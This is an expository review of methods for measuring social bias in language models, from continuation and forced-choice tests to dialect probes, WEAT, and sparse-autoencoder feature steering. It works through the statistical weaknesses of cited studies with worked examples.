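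The interval covers only the random variation from sampling continuations of these two openings. "Left the church" can also mean giving up a faith, which might change some continuations for reasons unrelated to crime. Earlier work cited in *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) found little correlation between bias scores from different sentence templates, so the choice of opening can affect the result. A sound test would use dozens of openings and resample both the openings and the continuations when computing the interval.

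Someone also has to read the continuations that mention crime to see whether the man is the criminal or the victim. Suppose he is the victim in 25 of the 62 mosque continuations and in 3 of the 31 church continuations. Removing those leaves 37 and 28, and the interval for the gap runs from −7 to 25 per 1,000. The model still writes about crime more often after "mosque", but little evidence remains that it makes the Muslim man the criminal more often.

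The best-known continuation test had this weakness. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave GPT-3, then the largest language model, the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They classed 66 of the completions as violent, compared with about 15 per cent when the opening named Christians instead. The violent completions varied in weapons and setting, so GPT-3 was not just repeating a few memorised headlines. When they asked GPT-3 to complete an analogy about "Muslim", it produced "terrorist" or a related word 23 per cent of the time.

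A gap of about 50 points is far too large to be due to chance. But Abid and colleagues counted a completion as violent if it contained any word or part of a word from a list that included "shot" and "ax". In one completion in their supplement, the two men order "two shots of vodka", which would count as violent under this method.

*Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) replicated the test on a later GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to avoid biased and toxic text. With the same opening and a close variant, about 3 per cent of the completions about Muslims contained violence, and none of those about Christians or Hindus did. In 27 per cent of the violent completions, the people in the prompt were not the perpetrators, so the original 66 per cent may be too high as a measure of Muslims committing violence.

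The drop did not last. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, found that replacing the religious label with common names from each religion raised the rate of violent completions several-fold. ChatGPT, a newer system, showed a much stronger bias whether the prompt used religious labels or names. A rate of violent completions therefore applies only to the model version and the way of naming the group that were tested.

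Continuation tests suit base models, which continue whatever text they are given. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured the writer's own group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the models with further training did. If a model almost never writes about crime, even thousands of samples may show no gap between groups, although the model may still have a bias that a different prompt would reveal.

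### Making the model choose

Forced-choice questions avoid the problem of rare events. The researcher asks a yes/no question about a person, changes the name or group, and compares the answers. If the model's probabilities are available, the researcher can also compare the probability of "yes" and detect differences too small to change the answer. The method is less realistic, however, because it forces the model to give a judgement that it might never give without being asked.

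A binary answer can also hide a difference between groups. Törnberg's models had to output 1 if a statement was more likely than not to be true of the author, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model put the chance of having been in prison at 2 per cent for Emily and 20 per cent for Omar. It would output 0 for both, despite the tenfold difference.

That is one reason to be cautious about the result closest to Abid and colleagues' question. Across the 19 models, Arab names had almost no effect on answers to the question about prison. The average gap was 0.2 percentage points, and only 4 models answered yes more often for Arab names. Eighteen models judged people with Arab names *less* angry. But the list of 40 Arab names includes Arlene, Shari, Alain and Rajesh, which would weaken any effect, and an Arab name signals ethnicity more directly than religion. The result is evidence against a large, general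 penalty for Arab names, but the models might still associate Islam with violence.

Question sets with right answers make forced choices easier to score. BBQ, a widely used English set, describes a short scene with two people from different groups and asks which of them did something. A question in its style might mention a Muslim man and a Christian man at a police station and ask who had been arrested. In some versions the scene does not contain the answer, so the model should say that it cannot tell. In others the scene makes the answer clear, and researchers can check whether the model makes more mistakes when that answer goes against a stereotype. Using both versions, researchers can distinguish biased guesses from reading errors.

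SHADES extends the approach to stereotypes from many parts of the world, in 16 languages. It can show whether a model rejects a stereotype in English but accepts it in another language. But both sets test only the stereotypes their makers included, and a model can learn to answer "cannot tell" in a familiar format without changing what it writes elsewhere. Religion is only one part of such collections, and *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) notes that few papers study it in depth.

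The mix of examples in a test set can reverse a result. Orgad and Belinkov trained a model to predict people's occupations from their biographies, then measured the correlation between the share of women in each occupation and the gap in the model's precision between women and men. On the original test set, the correlation was 0.71. After they removed test examples so that each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the correlation for the same model was −0.89.

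Showing a model two people together can also reveal bias that separate questions miss. Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked models to link stereotypical traits to tweets in standard and African American English that expressed the same intent. The bias was larger when the models saw both tweets together. Further training reduced the average gap for some traits when the models judged tweets separately, but this improvement did not reliably extend to direct comparisons. Someone who tested only separate judgements would overestimate how well the training worked.

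### Signalling the group without naming it

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) introduced the dialect method in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapting an experiment from sociolinguistics. They gave models a text in African American English, such as a sentence beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", or its counterpart in standard English, and asked about the speaker without mentioning race. They tested 12 models from five families, and GPT-4 was the newest model.

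The models linked African American English to adjectives more negative than any recorded in surveys of American attitudes to Black people since 1933. When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans by name, the same models gave much more positive adjectives. In hypothetical court cases, the models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and more likely to sentence them to death.

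Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text to check whether the models were reacting to unfamiliar text. African American English may be unfamiliar to models because it is rare in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that it makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in some major training datasets. Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against dialects or errors could not account for the stereotypes.

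Models available in early 2026 still show the effect. Törnberg gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 16 other models matched texts in standard and African American English. When asked whether the author was hireable, the models answered "yes" on average 31 percentage points less often for African American English. In the most extreme case, Llama 4 Maverick never judged the author of a standard text likely to have been in prison, but did so for 22 per cent of the texts in African American English. Törnberg used only 15 pairs of introductions, converted from one dialect to the other by applying a list of grammatical features, so natural speech might produce smaller or larger gaps.

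*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found weaker effects. It measured how dialect changed the probability that ten models gave to positive and negative adjectives in housing scenarios. As a control, it replaced the dialects with trivial differences, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Dialect had only a modestly larger effect than colour preferences. With 582,400 observations, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so the comparison with colour preferences gives a better idea of the effect's size.

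### Pairing words

A model can reject a stereotype when asked about it directly and still reproduce it in a task that seems unrelated. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* by adapting the Implicit Association Test from psychology. The original test measures how quickly people sort words into categories. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so the adapted version measures its choices.

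*What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024), a blog post about an early version of the study, quotes one of the prompts. It gives the model a list of words such as "home", "parents", "wedding" and "management", and asks it to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. One simple score is the share of work words assigned to Ben minus the share of home words assigned to him. If Ben gets seven of eight work words and one of eight home words, the score is 0.75. A model that ignored gender would average zero.

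Bai and colleagues tested eight models that developers had trained to avoid biased answers and that passed standard tests. Across 21 stereotypes, including links between race and criminality, race and weapons, and gender and science, they found widespread associations in the same direction as human stereotypes. The associations also predicted the models' choices in related decisions. Training models to avoid biased answers apparently changes their replies to direct questions more than these choices.

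The prompt gives the model almost no information except the stereotype. A model that used its training on gender roles to predict the expected answer would score the same as one that applied those roles to people. The link with decisions makes the result more important, because a decision can do harm whatever produced it. But the decisions were also artificial, and pairing "Ben" with "management" does not show how often the model would make a manager male in a story.

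### Realistic tasks

Longer tasks are closer to ordinary use. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), a benchmark of anti-Muslim bias, contains case files for loan applications, refugee claims, job applications and content moderation. The versions of each file differ only in a phrase that reveals the person's religion, and the evidence is ambiguous enough to support either decision. In the refugee task, the model writes a one-paragraph summary for an official. A summary could mention every fact and still put the doubts about a Muslim applicant first, and a yes/no question would miss that bias. Mohammad and Sheikh also point out that BBQ was not designed to measure links between religion and violence.

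They describe the numbers in their main results table as illustrative placeholders, so the paper contributes a design but no usable measurements. Their main score for decisions, the average *absolute* difference between the two versions of a case, can also be high when a model is unbiased. A model that approved loans by tossing a coin would have no bias, but it would decide matched cases differently half the time and score 50 percentage points. The signed difference, which they also propose to report, would average zero.

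Long texts are hard to score, and human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. Mohammad and Sheikh do this to detect violent content, and people check a tenth of the output. But model judges can be biased too. In Törnberg's experiment, 18 of 19 models rated texts with Black names as more aggressive than otherwise identical texts with White names, by about one percentage point on average. Replacing names and religious terms with neutral placeholders before the judge reads a text would remove this effect of names, although dialect and context might still reveal the group.

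### The first comparison of internal and output scores

Researchers call measures of a model's internal values *intrinsic* and measures of its behaviour *extrinsic*. They began comparing the two with *word embeddings*, an older technology that assigns each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. The usual intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a word $w$ and two sets of words $A$ and $B$, it first computes

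$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b),$$

where the cosine is near 1 when two vectors point in almost the same direction. If $A$ contains crime words and $B$ contains neutral words, a positive $s$ means that $w$ is closer to crime. WEAT then compares two sets of target words, such as Muslim names $X$ and Christian names $Y$:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}.$$

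Suppose that two Muslim names have $s$ values of 0.15 and 0.05, and two Christian names have −0.15 and −0.25. The means differ by 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.158, so $d=1.9$. If a debiasing method halved all four values, the difference and the standard deviation would both halve, so $d$ would still be 1.9. WEAT's effect size has a similar problem to the Violence Association Index, since neither measures the absolute strength of an association.

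Many researchers tried to reduce WEAT scores because they assumed this would make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word embeddings, computed WEAT, built an application with the embeddings, and measured how differently it performed for different groups. They then made the embeddings more or less biased, by removing some training sentences or by moving the vectors, and repeated the measurements.

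The two applications were hate-speech detection, in English and Spanish, and coreference resolution, which works out, for example, whether "she" in a sentence refers to the nurse or the farmer. Across hundreds of models, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no relationship between WEAT and application bias that held in general. For coreference, the two had a moderate positive correlation with embeddings trained using word2vec, but none with those trained using fastText, another method. For English hate speech, they found no overall relationship with either method, partly because, on one measure of performance, the correlation was positive when they moved the vectors and negative when they removed sentences.

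Even before any changes, the two kinds of embedding gave opposite output biases, so finding out which group the detector served better required testing the detector. With fastText, its precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

### Measuring the same bias twice

One objection is that many of these comparisons matched unrelated biases. One WEAT list measures whether words for men are closer to mathematics and words for women are closer to the arts, while the coreference test measures whether the system links doctors with male pronouns. There is no strong reason to expect a system with more of one bias to have more of the other.

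Orgad and Belinkov tested the effect of such a mismatch on their models for predicting occupations. Their intrinsic measure was how easily a probe could extract gender from the model's representations. When they computed it on the same biographies as the output measure, the two measures were clearly related ($r^2=0.567$). When they computed it on sentences from a coreference test, $r^2$ fell to 0.025. The output scores were the same in both comparisons, so the drop came from changing the text used for the internal measurement. Quirks of the biographies that affect both scores could partly explain the closer match, but the application has to deal with those quirks too.

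Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the earlier work but used the occupations and pronouns from the coreference test to compute WEAT on 45 versions of the embeddings. The correlation between WEAT and the coreference system's bias was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 for the standard WEAT lists.

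Matching the words did not help much with hate speech, where the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference depends on the association between two particular words, which is what WEAT measures. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on much more than whether it contains hateful words. A story about a man leaving a mosque seems closer to the tweet than to coreference, because the model writes many words and can change the story's direction at each one.

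The high correlations for coreference come from the 45 versions that Katô and Miyao created by strengthening or weakening associations between the kinds of words that both measures used. Moving those words changed both scores, but WEAT might still fail to predict which of two ordinary embeddings would produce the fairer system. Even with a WEAT score of zero, the coreference system performed about 10 points better on stereotypical sentences, so WEAT could not replace the output test.

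### BiasLens

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, brought this comparison to language models and sparse autoencoders. Their method, BiasLens, measures whether a target concept is closer to one of two reference concepts inside a model. For gender bias about doctors, the target is "doctor" and the references are "male" and "female". It works in three steps:

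1. GPT-4o writes 150 short sentences about each concept. At every layer, a probe learns to distinguish the model's activations on these sentences from its activations on 150 random web passages, which gives a direction for the concept.
2. The model reads a neutral prompt, and the researchers steer its activations along that direction until the probe is 99.9 per cent confident that the concept is present. An SAE encodes the final layer before and after steering. The difference between the two codes, after rescaling each, is the concept's vector $C$.
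3. The bias score compares the vectors:

$$S=\big|\cos(C_{\text{target}},C_{\text{ref1}})-\cos(C_{\text{target}},C_{\text{ref2}})\big|.$$

The absolute value removes the direction of the bias. If the target were "criminal" and the references were "Muslim" and "Christian", a high score would not show which religion was closer to "criminal", but comparing the two cosines would.

Gao and colleagues report strong agreement with established measures, with a Spearman correlation above 0.85. But their main output measures had nothing to do with social groups. They had three models classify restaurant and film reviews as positive or negative, and tested whether mentioning a concept such as food, service or music affected the results. They then compared these effects with the BiasLens scores for six concepts. Four ways of measuring the effect gave very different correlations with BiasLens:

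| Output measure | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in overall classification performance (F1) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Gap in recognising positive reviews | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Sensitivity to changed sentiment words | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Gap in how often the model predicts each sentiment | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Only 4 of these 12 correlations are above 0.85: three in the Gemma models and the perfect correlation in Llama. In Llama, BiasLens ranks the six concepts in the same order as one output measure and in almost the opposite order to another. This is partly because the output measures also rank the concepts differently from each other.

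Six concepts are a very small sample. Spearman's correlation compares rankings, and for six items it is $1-\sum d^2/35$, where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. A correlation of 0.94 means that the rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbouring items. Of the 720 possible orders, 6 agree at least that well with a given ranking, so a random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of doing so. Several correlations this high are unlikely to be luck alone, but a correlation of −0.94 is just as unlikely by chance and indicates the opposite relationship.

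Gao and colleagues also used different steering prompts for different models. For restaurant reviews, they used "From the moment I arrived" in Gemma-2-2B and "This is how I began the review:" in Llama. They chose prompts partly for how well steering worked on them, and acknowledge that relying on a single prompt could make the scores vary. Repeating the comparison with 20 prompts per model would show how much the scores depend on the prompt.

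The comparison most relevant to stereotypes used occupations and gender. In the three models, BiasLens scores had correlations of 0.79, 0.73 and 0.42 with a sentence version of WEAT, another internal measure, but only 0.49, 0.31 and 0.15 with a test of the probability each model assigned to sentences pairing an occupation with "he" or "she". Gao and colleagues count that test as intrinsic, but Orgad and Belinkov classify such probabilities as output, because the model uses them to choose words. By that classification, BiasLens agreed least with the test closest to what a model would say about men and women.

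Gao and colleagues report in an appendix that they steered a model towards "music" while it wrote about a film. The share of active features related to music rose from zero to about 15 per cent, but the text never mentioned music. They present this as a strength, because BiasLens can detect a concept that the text does not reveal. But anyone using that share to predict the text would have wrongly expected it to mention music.

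### From a correlation to one sentence

Simbeck and Mahran collected no generated text, so we do not know whether their Violence Association Index predicts any output. One could run the mosque and church openings through their five models and compare the gaps in the output with the index. Five models can be ranked in only 120 ways, so even a perfect match between the two rankings would happen by chance once in 120 tries. A convincing study would need dozens of models. If it found a high correlation, the index would be useful for deciding which models to test first.

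It would not show that the shared features caused the gap. Let $T_m$ be how often the training text of model $m$ connects Muslims with crime, and suppose that this affects the internal score $I_m$ and the output gap $O_m$ separately:

$$I_m=a\,T_m+e_m,\qquad O_m=b\,T_m+u_m.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are positive and the random terms $e_m$ and $u_m$ are small, the two scores will be almost perfectly correlated across models. But the equation for $O_m$ does not include $I_m$, so ablating the features behind the internal score would not change the output gap, which the model would be producing through other features.

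Even if some of the shared features did contribute to the gap, a correlation across models would not identify which ones. Islam shares 45 features with violence in Gemma-2-2B. One of them might account for most of the gap while the other 44 have no effect, or all 45 might contribute a little.

In the invented example, the model mentioned a crime in 62 continuations after "mosque" and in 31 after "church". If the word "mosque" only ever adds mentions of crime, about half of the 62 would have occurred anyway. A researcher cannot tell from the counts whether a particular robbery is one of the added mentions, let alone whether a particular feature was active when the model wrote it. To find that out, the researcher would have to change the feature while the model processes that text and measure how the probability of the robbery changes.

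## Testing whether a feature's label predicts its effect on text

Researchers who change a feature while a model writes usually choose it by its label, which is based on the texts that activate it. A feature labelled "violent attacks" might make the model write about attacks, or it might only activate when the prompt mentions one. Several studies from 2024 to 2026 compared what activates a feature with the effect of changing it, and the two often don't match.

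### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish *input features*, which respond to particular words in the text, from *output features*, which make the model more likely to write particular words. They score every feature on both properties.

Both scores use a list of the 20 tokens whose logits the feature raises most when its direction goes straight through the output matrix, much like the lists on Neuronpedia. Call this list $L$. For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and note the token in each sentence where the activation peaks. If $A$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that are also on the list:

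$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{|A\cap L|}{|A|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the activation of the strongest feature on that prompt. They then find the token in $L$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If its rank is $r$, its probability $p$ and the size of the vocabulary $|V|$, then

$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p,\qquad S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

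In practice, the rank makes little difference to the output score. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a token ranked 1,000th is still counted at 99 per cent of its probability. The score is therefore close to the increase in probability of the most likely word on the list.

One feature at layer 8 activates on forms of the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of forms of "hair". When this feature was steered, the model continued "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess.

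Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. High input scores typically appeared in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both. So if a feature in an early layer is active on both "mosque" and "bomb", the overlap is weak evidence of which words the model will produce.

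However, a low output score doesn't rule out an effect, because the test covers only one prompt, one next token and the words on one list. A feature that gradually turned a story towards a robbery over thirty words could score zero.

The output score is still useful for choosing features to steer. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, combines scores for whether an answer includes the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The AxBench paper reported scores of 0.191 and 0.140 for SAE features at two layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT. Arad and colleagues obtained 0.546 and 0.470 after removing features with output scores below 0.1, and they describe the improvement as two- to threefold. But their own run without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering nearly doubled the score at one layer and raised it by about a fifth at the other. Simply asking for the concept in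 the prompt scored about 1.07.

### Describing a feature by its effect

One way to improve labels is to base them on what a feature does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual labels, based on top-activating texts, with labels from two other methods. In VocabProj, a language model writes the label from the tokens that the feature's direction promotes or suppresses most through the output matrix. TokenChange, the only method of the three that involves an intervention, amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and has a language model write the label from the tokens whose logits changed most.

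They tested each description in two ways:

- *Input test*: a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature, according to the description, and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average.
- *Output test*: the researchers generate three sets of texts, one while amplifying the feature and two while amplifying other random features. A language model has to pick the set that matches the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

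The usual labels, which are based on activating texts, did better on the input test, while descriptions based on a feature's effects did better on the output test. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, the usual labels passed the output test for 49 per cent of features, compared with 57 per cent for VocabProj and 55 per cent for TokenChange. All three beat guessing, but even VocabProj failed for more than four in ten features. Combining the methods gave the best results on both tests.

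One feature is active on text about business competition, and amplifying it promotes the concept of war. Both descriptions can be right, since together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A feature that is active on "mosque" and promotes "attack" could have a similarly narrow role, such as in news reports about attacks on mosques. Someone who saw only the list of promoted words might conclude that the model associates Muslims with committing violence.

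Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, one description was broader than the other, or the two described different but compatible aspects. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so outright disagreement may be more common among features in general.

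### What the weights show

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, estimate a feature's role from the model's weights, without collecting any texts. The simple SAE described earlier uses one direction $d_i$ both to compute a feature's activation and to add the feature back into the reconstruction. Most later SAEs learn a separate direction $e_i$ for the first job. Comparing $e_i$ with the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model shows which words should activate the feature. Comparing $d_i$ with the output matrix shows which words it should promote:

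$$\text{input tokens: } W_E\,e_i,\qquad \text{output tokens: } W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

Here $W_E$ has one row for each input token. Liu and Deng class a feature as *semantic* if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B promote a coherent set of words. The share depends on the cutoffs, which they set at the median of one layer about two thirds of the way through each model.

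In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers promote a coherent set of words, but more than half do at the last layer. Many early features respond to a coherent set of input words, but almost no features do after the first third of the model. This agrees with what Arad and colleagues found in Gemma.

Features that fail the test may have other functions. A feature can change the vector for "mosque", which the next attention layer uses to compute how relevant tokens are to each other. The feature could then make later words draw more information from "mosque" without directly promoting any word about religion or crime. Neither a list of promoted tokens nor a label would reveal this role.

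Liu and Deng tested the predicted output words by ablation. At each layer they tested, they removed 100 semantic features and compared each with a non-semantic feature that was active at the same token and had a direction of matched length. Removing the semantic feature changed the logit of the predicted word more in 88 to 100 per cent of the pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic features. The weights therefore predict a feature's direct effect on its own top word well, but predicting the effect on a whole story is much harder.

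### Steering social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure what bias-related features do. A team led by Esin Durmus steered Claude 3 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. They chose 29 features related to social bias and political views from the 34-million-feature dictionary and varied a steering factor from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, steering had relatively little effect on general-knowledge tests. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable.

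Some features, but not all, had the effects their labels suggested. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent. But raising a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" over the same range increased the model's gender-bias score on BBQ by 10 per cent, although the label suggests the feature would make a model fairer. The label describes only the topic of the texts that activate the feature. The researchers suggest that the model may have overemphasised gender when they strengthened the feature.

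The gender feature also raised the score for age bias by 13 per cent, even though it isn't necessarily active on text about age. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, compared with only 3.9 per cent for a feature about immigration itself. Anthropic calls these *off-target effects*. Testing the gender feature only on gender questions would have shown an effect, but not that the effect extended beyond gender.

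Strengthening features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories, although the neutrality feature may have slightly lowered accuracy. This shows that a feature can influence social bias without representing any particular group.

The numbers are rough because the team estimated the probability of each answer from only ten samples per question. They steered the model while it processed the question as well as the answer, so some effects may come from a change in how it interpreted the question. The main post includes no comparison with random directions of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the age effect came from the gender feature and how much from disturbing the model.

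### One feature at several strengths

Testing a feature at a single strength can give the wrong idea of what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, whose permutation test appeared earlier, steered a feature of Qwen3-1.7B that was most active when the model said it had no thoughts or feelings. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" and asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" at five strengths, with 96 answers for each:

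| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

The strength is the length of the added vector. The model's own vectors at that layer averaged about 1,577 in length on the test prompts. At a strength of 500, the model described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection" instead of giving disclaimers. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, strengthening it should not have removed them.

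But only 12 of these 96 answers were well formed, meaning that they had a reasonably varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for failed text, which looks for very short answers and for words or characters repeated many times in a row, flagged none of the steered answers. Other studies that rely on such checks may have mistaken broken text for a change in behaviour.

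A feature in Gemma-2-2B-IT gave a cleaner result. Steering it to −200 reduced disclaimers from 97 to 61 per cent and raised the share of answers written mainly as "we" from 6 to 100 per cent. The vocabulary stayed almost as varied as before, and 89 per cent of the answers passed the stricter check. So one direction can produce two different styles of coherent text, and the feature's label described only one of them.

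We don't know how common this is. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features of the Qwen model and found no further convincing case, mainly because the model began to repeat itself at the strengths needed to change its style. With another feature, the model used fewer of the expected words at high strength, but 89 per cent of those outputs were loops or strings of unrelated words.

### Removing several features at once

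Ablating one feature may have little effect if others can produce the same effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three features of the Qwen model related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Steering against any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they steered against all three, the model kept the layout of a recipe but filled parts of it with meaningless codes.

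This might happen simply because three changes add up to a bigger one. The combined vector's length depends on the angles between the three directions. With cosines of −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, the sum of three vectors of length 1 has length

$$\sqrt{3+2(-0.018+0.236+0.110)}\approx1.91.$$

A joint strength of 500 therefore adds a vector of length about 955, so a fair comparison is one feature, or one random direction, at a strength of about 1,000. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen checked that these interventions changed the length and angle of the model's vectors by similar amounts, then counted outputs with placeholder codes. The joint intervention produced them in 7 of 72 completions, about 39 times the rate for 50 random directions (6 of 2,400).

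The seven cases came from only a few prompts, so comparing results on a single prompt is more informative. On the tomato soup prompt, the codes appeared in 4 of 12 recipes with the joint intervention and in 2 of 400 with random directions. Five other sets of three features, matched in size, produced no codes in 360 completions, although they damaged the text in other ways.

Steering along random directions also damaged the text, reducing vocabulary variety to about 65 per cent of its normal level, the same as steering with a single feature at that strength. A researcher who compared the steered model only with the unsteered one could therefore blame the feature for damage that almost any large change would cause. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the apparent difference between steering against three features and against one disappeared once the interventions were the same size. The 7 in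 72 result is good evidence about those three features in Qwen, but a joint effect needs testing in each model.

In Gemma-2-2B, Islam shares 45 features with violence. Removing them one at a time could miss an effect, while removing them all at once could damage the text regardless of what they represent. Researchers would therefore need to remove all 45 and compare the result with removing many other sets of 45 features that are equally active on the same text and change the vectors by similar amounts.

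### The same feature in different contexts

Even at a fixed strength, a feature's effect can depend on the sentence. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. For a context $c$, let $\bar h^{(c)}$ be the SAE's reconstruction of the model's vector and $\hat h_j^{(c)}$ the reconstruction without feature $j$. They run the rest of the model on both and subtract the resulting logits:

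$$\Delta_j^{(c)}=\phi\big(\hat h_j^{(c)}\big)-\phi\big(\bar h^{(c)}\big)$$

The function $\phi$ stands for the remaining layers and the output matrix. Starting from the reconstruction in both cases keeps the SAE's own errors from counting as an effect of the feature. The result is a list of changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers repeat this in up to 64 contexts and calculate the average cosine between the changes:

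$$C_j=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a\ne b}\cos\big(\Delta_j^{(a)},\Delta_j^{(b)}\big)$$

If $C_j$ is near 1, removing the feature has nearly the same pattern of effects every time. Hoang and colleagues applied the test to Gemma-2-2B with three types of SAE. One used the sparsity penalty described earlier (ReLU), one kept a fixed number of the largest activations (TopK), and the third, Matryoshka Batch TopK, limited the average number over a batch and nested smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. They selected features that help change the country the model gives for a city, such as making it place Paris in Japan:

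| SAE type | Features with enough data | One stable direction | Effects within a few directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Only 25 of these 10,632 features, about 0.2 per cent, had one stable direction. The result was similar for 239 features selected because they were consistently active when the model copied words, applied rules from the prompt or translated. Only 3 had a stable direction, yet some of the 239 were important to the model's performance. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to groups of words and the model had to find the right label. Removing nine features reduced accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent, while removing random sets of equally active features left it at about 94 per cent. A feature used for copying must promote a different word each time the word to copy changes,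 so it can be essential without having a fixed effect on the vocabulary.

These results cover one layer of one small model, and features about social groups might behave differently from city-country features. The test is also stricter than a question about crime requires. Suppose removing a feature lowers the logit of "robbed" by 2 in one story and the logit of "stole" by 2 in another, and changes nothing else. The feature promoted a crime in both stories, but the cosine between the two effects is 0, so the test finds no stable direction. To test for a crime association, we should measure the total probability of crimes in many contexts instead of the similarity between complete lists of logits.

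### How much depends on the dictionary

The features an SAE finds depend on its random starting values, as Delisle and Tan showed, and on the size of its dictionary. In *feature splitting*, a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In the related effect of *absorption*, a broad feature does not activate on some examples because a more specific feature covers them.

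*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows mathematically that the training objective can cause both. If one feature is active only when another is, training can reduce the loss by rearranging them. For example, even if a model represents "mosque" as a kind of building, an ideal SAE would not keep a mosque feature that is active only alongside a building feature. A larger dictionary might also split a general violence feature into features for bombings, shootings and assaults, which could change the number of features that Islam shares with violence even though the model is the same. Steering with only one of the split features may not be enough. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing only the features most correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to steer it, and that including split features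 could help.

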